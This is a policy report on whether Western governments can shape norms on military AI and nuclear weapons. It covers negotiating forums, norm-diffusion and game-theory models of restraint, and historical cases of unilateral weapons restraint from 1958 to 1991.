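# The role Western governments could play in setting norms on military AI and nuclear weapons

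## Which weapons, forums and governments are meant?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage or proposing which building to strike. No treaty deals specifically with it. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and a treaty has restricted their spread since 1970. The two subjects now overlap because AI could be used in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry the order to respond.

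Three of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises are Western, and one of them, the United States, is also a leading developer of military AI. But several of the governments that press hardest for new prohibitions are Western too. The question is whether Western governments, by restraining themselves and proposing rules, can limit what other states do, above all China and Russia.

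### Norms, political commitments and treaties

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A political commitment is a public promise by governments that has no legal force. A legally binding instrument, usually a treaty or a protocol attached to one, obliges the states that join it.

Landmines illustrate the difference between a norm, a political commitment and a legal duty. Most people think it wrong to leave behind explosives that a child may step on ten years after a war, and a government may avoid such mines simply because it expects to be condemned for using them. That expectation is a norm. If the defence minister then announces that the army will stop using anti-personnel mines, the government has made a political commitment, which the next minister can withdraw with another announcement. A government that joins a mine protocol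 takes on a legal duty. One such protocol, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and allows mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves only inside fenced, monitored and marked areas. A state that has joined the protocol and lays them elsewhere breaks international law.

Treaties are not always the strongest of these three, because a treaty places no duty on a state that stays outside it, and governments sometimes break treaties they have joined. A norm can influence a government that has signed nothing, although it is much harder to tell whether it has done so.

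### Three uses of military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy is an early example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles, searches for air-defence radar signals and dives onto the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. The operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). UN documents call the lethal kind "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

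Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, since a remote pilot chooses the target and fires. Some autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. The Harpy, for example, dates from around 1990 and works by matching radio signals. AI widens the range of things a weapon can look for, but can also make its behaviour harder to predict or explain.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to a human who decides. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks objects it identifies as possible targets and helps staff match a target with a weapon. An officer still approves the strike. The worry is that an officer with hundreds of suggestions and little time may approve them without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias".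 The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), reproduced by AGORA, mentions automation bias by name and says governments should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits.

The third use is in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. One task for AI there is to screen data from infrared satellites and radars for signs of a missile launch and estimate whether an alarm is real. Such software doesn't fire weapons, but it can mislead a leader who has only minutes to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system that did the same job without modern AI reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

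All three uses raise the issue of human control, the requirement that people rather than machines decide to use force and be able to stop it. Governments disagree about how strict this requirement should be. A strict interpretation requires a person to approve each target, while a looser one only requires a commander to set the area, time and type of target beforehand and be able to call the weapon off.

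The uses are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The Declaration describes autonomy as a spectrum, and a system that proposes targets to a person could, after a software change, attack them without waiting for approval. An outside observer might see no difference. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a particular attack. This makes it harder to check whether a state is keeping a promise.

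### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its rules come up constantly.

- Distinction: an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may aim only at the military side.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
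- Precautions: an attacker must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon or calling off an attack that has become unlawful.

An enemy radar is a lawful target, but whether a strike on it is proportionate depends on how many civilians are nearby at the time. The crew launches a Harpy before knowing which radar it will find. Anews reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit make it hard to comply with the rules protecting civilians. This objection has much less force against an autonomous weapon confined to a stretch of empty sea for twenty minutes than against one that roams over a city for hours.

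Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also imposes a duty that applies before any war begins. Each party must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons, and the Political Declaration lists such reviews among the steps states should take. The Article 36 duty is a weak check on other states because each government reviews its own weapons and the article does not oblige it to publish the result.

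Governments that oppose a new treaty, including the United States, have argued that applying this law carefully is enough. Supporters of a treaty agree that the law applies, but argue that its rules were written for human attackers and do not specify how much human judgement an attack requires.

### Where governments negotiate

The broadest forum is the United Nations General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 member states, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. Article 11 of the UN Charter empowers the Assembly to make recommendations on disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. The Assembly's decisions do not legally bind governments but carry the weight of world opinion, according to *United Nations General Assembly*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit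 that works on nuclear risks.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, can produce binding rules. It consists of a framework treaty and five protocols, each on a type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. Any party may propose another protocol, which is why the talks on autonomous weapons take place there. A protocol binds only the states that join it. UNODA counted 126 parties to the Convention in July 2023, of which 109 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on unexploded munitions. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and did not decide whether it would be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

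The NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and commits the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament. Its parties hold a review conference every five years to assess how they have carried out the treaty and earlier commitments, and to agree on next steps, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The treaty still binds its parties if a conference ends without an agreed document, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the 2026 conference (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

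The last two forums are outside the UN, and governments choose whether to take part. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, and South Korea hosted the second. The United States announced its Political Declaration at the first summit, and the State Department described it as "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. Endorsing states say that they "will" implement its measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. Nobody inspects them, and the text sets no penalty. A state can take part in one process without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because they began in the same week in the same city.

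| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote or consensus | Recommendations without legal force |
| CCW | 128 states | Consensus | New protocols bind the states that join them |
| NPT review conferences | 191 states | Consensus in practice; the rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort | The treaty binds; final documents are political commitments |
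| REAIM summits | Governments that attend, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Each government decides whether to endorse the closing text | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration | Governments that endorse it: 47 by November 2023 | Each government decides for itself; endorsers discuss further measures | Political commitment |

The figure of 47 comes from Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article for the Pentagon's news service.

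### Why one state can stop a text

Consensus means that no state formally objects to a text. A government with doubts can stay silent and let the text pass, but a single objection stops it. In the CCW, one state can therefore block a text that the other 127 support.

Under a two-thirds rule, by contrast, if all 128 CCW parties voted, 86 could adopt a text and it would take 43 to defeat it. Draft rules for a review conference of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 treaty against landmines, provide for such a majority on matters of substance once efforts to reach general agreement have failed.

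The veto also weakens a text before anyone uses it, because negotiators soften the draft until the most reluctant governments can accept it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* makes this point about the CCW, where any deal was likely to be weak enough for every party to accept. A state can also hold up the procedure. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation, and that the parties ended up meeting informally. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, whose own access was at stake, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

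NPT review conferences seek consensus more from habit than because the rules require it. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, prints the draft rules for the 2026 conference. If every effort at consensus fails, the president defers the vote for 48 hours, after which two-thirds of those voting can adopt a text, provided that they also make up a majority of the states taking part. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recounts how the last three conferences failed to produce a document that everyone would accept. Western governments have blocked consensus as well as having it blocked by others. The United States did so in 2015, Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupies, and in 2026 the United States insisted on language faulting Iran that Iran would not accept.

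States probably accept this rule because those with the most weapons would not join, or would not stay, if others could outvote them. A text adopted over the objections of the United States, Russia or China would show what the majority wants, but it would not bind the militaries that matter most.

### Which governments count as Western

"Western governments" here means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the members of the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. This report refers to Japan and South Korea, close allies with their own interests in military AI and nuclear weapons, by name. The definition differs from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes Israel and Türkiye but leaves out Poland and most other EU members in eastern Europe.

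These governments do not vote as a bloc, and two General Assembly votes from late 2025 show roughly where they divide. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents of both texts. The first, on AI in nuclear command systems, demanded human control and oversight. It passed by 118 votes to 9, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France all voted against it. The second, on autonomous weapons, passed by 164 to 6, and only the United States of the three opposed it.

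The United States therefore belongs in a separate category. It promotes voluntary guidelines and has resisted moves towards binding rules, sometimes alongside Russia.

The United Kingdom and France form another group. Both have nuclear arsenals to protect and are NATO allies of the United States, and they tend to side with it on nuclear questions. They have more freedom to disagree with it on conventional weapons. Their vote against the nuclear resolution does not by itself show that they want machines to launch missiles, since a government can reject a resolution over other parts of its wording.

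Other governments want a treaty. CNA reports that before the CCW conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand joined Brazil, Mexico and Panama in proposing negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. These governments still disagree about nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while Belgium, which relies on NATO's nuclear protection, has not.

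Many Western governments do not fit neatly into any of the three camps. Canada, Germany and Australia have no nuclear weapons of their own and were not among the seven sponsors. Poland abstained on the autonomous weapons text that most of the EU supported.

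## How could restraint by some states change what others do?

China or Russia might copy the restraint that Western governments choose for themselves, though nothing obliges them to, for one of five reasons. A state may worry about its reputation, depend on an ally or supplier that insists on restraint, adopt a technical practice because it works, limit itself in exchange for limits on others, or arm less because it feels less threatened.

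### How norms emerge, spread and settle

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners whom they call "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the Red Cross, which promoted a treaty protecting medical staff and the wounded. Writing a norm into international rules usually helps it spread, because the rules clarify what counts as a violation.

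The second stage, the cascade, begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Until then, governments change mainly because of pressure at home. After that, they increasingly follow each other, encouraged by diplomatic praise and criticism and sometimes by sanctions or aid. Women's suffrage followed this pattern, with twenty states adopting it between 1848 and 1930 and some 48 more in the next twenty years. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the rule for granted, just as few officers today debate whether medics deserve protection.

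Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm cascade rarely starts before a third of all states, now about 65, have adopted the norm. But counting votes can mislead, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. Well over a third of UN members voted for the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, but the three Western nuclear powers, which own some of the systems in question, did not.

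Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can even spread because great powers oppose it. In both cases, campaigners and a group of leading states went ahead without the United States, Russia and China.

The life cycle describes past successes better than it predicts new ones. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. They suggest looking for excuses as a way to detect a norm before behaviour changes. When the United States explained at length why it needed landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them.

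### Reputation

A government may respond to praise and criticism because foreign approval helps it look legitimate at home, because it wants to belong among its peers, or because its leaders want to think well of themselves. This pressure works only if other governments can see what it does and recognise a violation. Clear and specific rules therefore have an advantage over vague ones, such as a requirement for "human control".

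A government must also care about the opinion of those judging it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread from countries that others regard as successful models, and in 1998 they thought this favoured Western norms. That assumption is weaker for China, whose government presents its own system as a model. Concern for status can also work against restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that developing states may buy high-tech weapons more for prestige than for fighting.

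Some technologies also attract more condemnation than others. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and few steps separate the cause from the injury. An autonomous weapon that kills a child fits this description. A decision-support system that steers an officer towards a bad target fits it less well, and nuclear early-warning software has no victims unless it fails catastrophically.

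### Leverage and technical practice

A government can make following its rules a condition of getting something that others need. A country that sells armed drones can require buyers to keep a person in charge of each strike, and a country that makes advanced chips can refuse to supply a military programme. An alliance can require members to test software before connecting it to shared networks. This works only if the other side needs what is offered and has no comparable supplier, and if the seller is willing to lose the sale. These conditions often hold for allies and small buyers, but less often for China and Russia, which make and export their own weapons. Withholding a component can also lead a rival to build its own.

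Technical practices can spread without any pressure. If one army develops a reliable way to test whether target-recognition software still works in fog, other armies have a selfish reason to copy it, because they don't want their weapons to attack their own side. Finnemore and Sikkink note that professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do things, so engineers and officers may carry such habits into policy.

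A state sometimes benefits from making a rival's weapons safer. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) recalls that around 1960 some American analysts hoped the Soviet Union would protect its missiles better, because a country that expects its missiles to survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. For a practice to spread in this way, it must help the state that adopts it even if no other state adopts it, and its inventor must disclose enough for others to copy it. But this process spreads safer weapons more readily than abstention, since an army with a better test for its autonomous drones may field them sooner.

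### The security dilemma

A government that accepts a norm in principle may still break it out of fear. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade. Two states that both want peace can therefore end up in an arms race.

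Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Even a state content with its borders then arms as an aggressor would. Military AI probably meets the second condition, since software that finds tanks works equally well for defending and invading armies. Whether AI favours attack or defence is much less clear, and may differ between drones, cyber operations and missile defence.

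Jervis considers states safest when defence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, because aggressors then reveal themselves by what they buy. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful, because if defence is clearly superior, all states have reason to buy defensive weapons, and others can learn little about their motives from those purchases. He concludes that states can safely show their intentions only when the two kinds of weapon are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

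### A worked example

Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the outcomes if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would build, and it favoured building.

In a simple game that includes this missing possibility, two rivals each decide whether to develop a new weapon, such as a drone that selects its own targets. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

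| | Rival restrains itself | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State develops | 3 in the first version, 5 in the second | 2 |

The state doesn't know whether its rival will restrain itself. Let p be the chance that the rival does, and suppose that developing alone is worth 3 to the state.

- Restraint pays 4 with chance p and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average.
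- Development pays 3 with chance p and 2 otherwise, which gives 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.
- Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means that p must be greater than 2/3.

If a state is 60 percent confident that its rival will abstain, restraint is worth 2.4 to it and development 2.6. It therefore develops the weapon, even though it would much rather both sides abstained. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

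Now suppose that developing alone is worth 5. Development is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, and restraint is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + 3p, which requires p to be greater than 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, restraint is never the better choice in a single round, even if the state is certain that its rival will abstain. This version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used that term for the choice between restricting military AI and keeping up with adversaries, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

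### Reciprocity and the chance of detection

Rival states usually face each other for decades, which changes the calculation. Suppose they play the second version every year and both start with restraint. If either detects the other cheating, both develop weapons from then on. Let q be the chance of detecting cheating in any one year, and d the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

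1. Cheating pays 5 instead of 4, an immediate gain of 1.
2. After detection, the cheater gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round. The value today of losing 2 each time is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d).
3. Detection happens with chance q, so the expected loss is 2qd/(1 − d).
4. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain of 1. Rearranging gives q ≥ (1 − d)/(2d).

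If d is 0.9, a detection chance of about 6 percent per round is enough to deter cheating. If d is 0.5, the chance has to be 50 percent, and if d is below a third, even certain detection doesn't deter it. A government that expects war within months puts little weight on later rounds (a low d), so it is much harder to deter than one planning for the next twenty years.

The result also depends on how much a government gains by developing the weapon alone. If developing alone were worth 9, the immediate gain would be 5 instead of 1, and the threshold would be five times as high, at about 28 percent for the patient government and impossible to meet for the impatient one.

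For reciprocity to work, each side must have some chance of detecting a violation, be able to resume its own programme, and care about the future. These conditions apply only to maintaining restraint that already exists. If both sides are already developing the weapon, neither gains by stopping alone.

*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a strictly reciprocal policy, one that matches every move, gives even hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about what they want. Western governments can accept this if they mainly want compliance, but it is a problem if they plan to become less vigilant later.

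### Reassurance by a costly signal

A state that fears attack may relax if it learns that its rival doesn't want to exploit it. The rival's assurances alone won't convince it, because a hostile government would give the same ones. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that a state can instead send a costly signal, a concession that only a trustworthy government would risk.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a numerical example with two states, each either benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting. Either type loses 1 if exploited and gets 0 if neither side cooperates. The states play twice, first over a minor issue and then over the main one. Suppose each side sees only a 20 percent chance that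 the other is benign, and the minor issue is worth a fraction *a* of the main one.

A hostile state can take advantage immediately, which gains it 0.4a on average but reveals its hostility. Or it can pretend to be benign, which loses it 0.6a on average in the first round but lets it gain 0.4 in the second by exploiting a trusting rival. Pretending is the better choice only if a is below 0.4.

A benign state that cooperates loses 0.4a in the first round and gains 0.4 in the second, while holding back is worth 0.2a. It therefore cooperates as long as a is no more than about 0.67. When a is between 0.4 and 0.67, only benign states make the concession, so making it shows that a state is benign. If the concession is smaller, other states would make it too, and if it is larger, even benign states would find it too dangerous.

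Kydd's model implies that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, because only the hostile state gives up something by not exploiting its rival. When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory, intermediate stakes helped benign players recognise each other, but players cooperated much less often than the model predicted, and even less often when initial trust was low. Volunteers are an imperfect guide to how defence ministers would behave, but there is little reason to think that ministers are more trusting.

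An unverifiable promise about software is a poor signal of restraint, because a hostile government can make the same promise without giving anything up. Cancelling a weapon that rivals can see and fear is a better signal, provided that doing so does not leave the country vulnerable.

### Osgood's small announced concessions

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a practical version of this idea decades earlier. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he reasoned that since the great powers already responded to each other's military moves, they might also respond to each other's restraint. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

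In rough outline, a government announces a small concession before making it, says it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites its rival to respond however it chooses. If the rival responds, the next concession can be riskier. The concessions should span different fields, including science and trade as well as weapons. According to the rules that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from Osgood's 1962 book, the government should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at once.

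This patience distinguishes GRIT from strict reciprocity, under which a state stops making concessions as soon as one goes unanswered. A state can safely be this patient only because the early steps are small. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes them as reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large and indisputable enough to convince an adversary that something has changed. President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the best-known attempt. States can make fewer concessions of this kind on military AI, because a rival can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere much more easily than a change in targeting software.

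### What the model leaves out

The example has two players, but many states develop military AI. The United States and China might both prefer mutual restraint but hesitate because of Russia. More players also make it harder to punish only the cheater, since resuming development threatens everyone who complied. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) finds that small first gestures can also build trust in a game with many players, but this shows only that cooperation is possible in principle.

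Real governments do not know the payoffs either. Nobody can say with much confidence how much a swarm of autonomous drones would be worth in a war between major powers, and if both sides overestimate it, they can mistake a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula also leaves out the risk that one side mistakes innocent behaviour for cheating, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

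Armies can adapt technology that private firms develop for civilian use, such as image recognition for cars or warehouses. A government that stops its own weapons programme may therefore leave the underlying technology in development, and its rival may reasonably wonder how quickly it could restart the programme. Firms can also make restraint harder to reverse, for instance by refusing military contracts, although a competing firm may accept them.

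### Does restraint reward a rival for going ahead?

Critics of unilateral restraint object that it makes a weapon more valuable to whoever keeps developing it. They are right in both versions of the example. When one state holds back, its rival's payoff from developing rises from 2 to 3 in the first and from 2 to 5 in the second.

But the rival's payoff from restraint rises too, from 0 to 4. A rational rival therefore follows in the first version, where taking advantage yields 3, but takes advantage in the second, where doing so yields 5. So the objection is decisive only if the rival is playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Slantchev, in a review of Kydd's later book on trust, observes that analysts usually assume this game.

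Restraint is also less risky for a state that could recover if its rival did not hold back. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a lead to survive a Soviet head start, while supporters thought that coming second would be close to catastrophic. The two camps disagreed about the payoff to a state that shows restraint when its rival does not, which is the 0 in the table.

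The answer probably depends on how AI is used. A country at war may gain a great deal from being the only side whose drones can keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio links, so a rival's restraint might not persuade it to hold back. It is much harder to see what a state would gain from being the only one to let software launch its nuclear weapons. If such software might fire by mistake, restraint could be the better choice whatever the rival does.

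## What happened when Western states gave up a weapon first?

Several times since 1958, the United States has stopped testing or given up a type of weapon before any treaty obliged it to. Its rivals have responded differently, as four cases show. When the United States suspended nuclear tests in 1958, Moscow did the same for almost three years. After Washington renounced biological weapons in 1969, Moscow joined a treaty banning them and secretly broke it. In 1991 the United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Moscow matched much of that step. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but neither Russia nor China has made the same promise.

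### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, as Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout was turning public opinion in many countries against testing.

Moscow made the first offer on 31 March 1958, when it announced that it would stop nuclear testing and called on Washington and London to do the same. It had just finished a long series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. The timing made President Eisenhower furious, according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023). The Western pause was therefore a reply to a Soviet proposal, and each government stopped only on condition that the others did.

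Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to pause nuclear testing. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that American designs got more explosive power from a given weight than Soviet ones, and that the gap would narrow if testing continued. He still opposed a pause without verification and wider disarmament measures, because it would end some American research. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought the American lead was a reason to stop testing. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was more concerned with foreign opinion. He argued that other countries would put little pressure on Moscow to accept American proposals as long as the United States insisted on testing.

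Eisenhower announced his decision on 22 August, a day after scientists from both sides finished a report in Geneva on how to detect tests. They estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions of one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) in the atmosphere, and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons. All three governments then hurried through more tests before the pause began on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out 17 in September and October. It carried out two more in the first days of November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook.

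The confidence about detection did not last. By January 1959 American scientists had analysed their latest underground tests and concluded that the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than five. Washington now wanted many more posts and visits to suspicious sites. Burr and Montford note that the new estimate was wrong, but it shaped the negotiations for years. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would usually accept about three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

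Some American officials thought imperfect checks would be enough. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, expected even these to discourage cheating. The repeated game in the previous section suggests the same for patient governments. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have been too damaging politically. But Robert Komer, on President Kennedy's staff, argued that the risk of secret tests would grow the longer the United States abstained. Eisenhower himself had approved experiments in October 1959 with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, which McDonnell considers at least a breach of the moratorium's spirit.

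No government was caught cheating during the testing pause. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American pause by two months, overruling the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which according to Time worried about their research on compact weapons with less fallout. When the extension ran out, the United States and the Soviet Union still refrained from testing but reserved the right to resume. Relations then deteriorated. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and Khrushchev renewed his threat to cut off Western access to Berlin. After meeting him in June 1961, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that Moscow would seem responsible. Moscow moved first, announcing on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it tested a weapon two days later. The United States followed on 15 September.

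Soviet logistical preparations to resume testing had probably begun in the spring of 1961, and design work had continued vigorously since 1958, according to an official's estimate in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The United States had to assemble its first test series at short notice and learned little from it. In October Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. The moratorium had not stopped either side from designing weapons or preparing to test them, and a monitoring system that only detected explosions would have given no warning that tests were about to resume.

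The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In 1963 they and the United Kingdom settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they are much easier to detect without inspectors than underground. The treaty removed most of the fallout, but France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Underground tests became routine. The restraint that lasted was the easiest to check, and it did little to slow the development of weapons.

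### Biological weapons, 1969

President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons on 25 November 1969 comes closest to pure unilateral restraint, because he did not make it conditional on Soviet actions. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), separated them from chemical weapons, which he kept to deter chemical attacks and retaliate if deterrence failed. It allowed only defensive biological research, such as work on vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

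Biological weapons were of little use to a country with a large nuclear arsenal. They take days to work, depend on wind and weather, and can infect the army that uses them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that because they are also cheap, it was not in the United States' interest to show poorer countries how to acquire such a weapon of mass killing.

The United Kingdom had proposed a convention banning biological weapons a few months earlier. Nixon (1969) supported its principles and promised to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that one treaty cover both kinds of weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. More than 180 states have joined it. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons,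 but it provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the convention.

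Soviet work on biological weapons dated back to the 1920s, so American restraint did not create this programme, but it did not reassure the people who ran the programme either. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. The renunciation was genuine, but for two decades the Soviet scientists it might have influenced had no way to confirm that.

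The norm against biological weapons seems to have had some effect. Soviet leaders hid their programme and lied about the anthrax deaths, which suggests that they expected condemnation. Most countries have never tried to build biological weapons, though many of them might have abstained anyway. The United States lost little by giving up its biological weapons first, because it could still deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons.

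### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

The largest of the four steps was also the one a rival matched fastest. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons in total. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

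The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that Gorbachev's measures, if carried out, would destroy almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical nuclear warheads. The agency doubted that he could carry them out and expected him to ask for American help.

These weapons had lost most of their purpose. American nuclear artillery in West Germany was there to stop an invasion by an alliance that no longer existed, and its shells would have landed in countries that were becoming friendly. The Soviet Union was breaking up, which gave both governments a reason to collect small and portable weapons quickly. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* says that Moscow was particularly worried about keeping control of those in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Strategic warheads, the kind meant for long-range attack, were also a danger. According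 to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), 3,429 of them were in republics other than Russia when the union ended.

Bush didn't entirely go first, either, because he took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016). The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* calls the measures "reciprocal unilateral pledges", which is about right because each side acted without a binding agreement but knew roughly what the other wanted.

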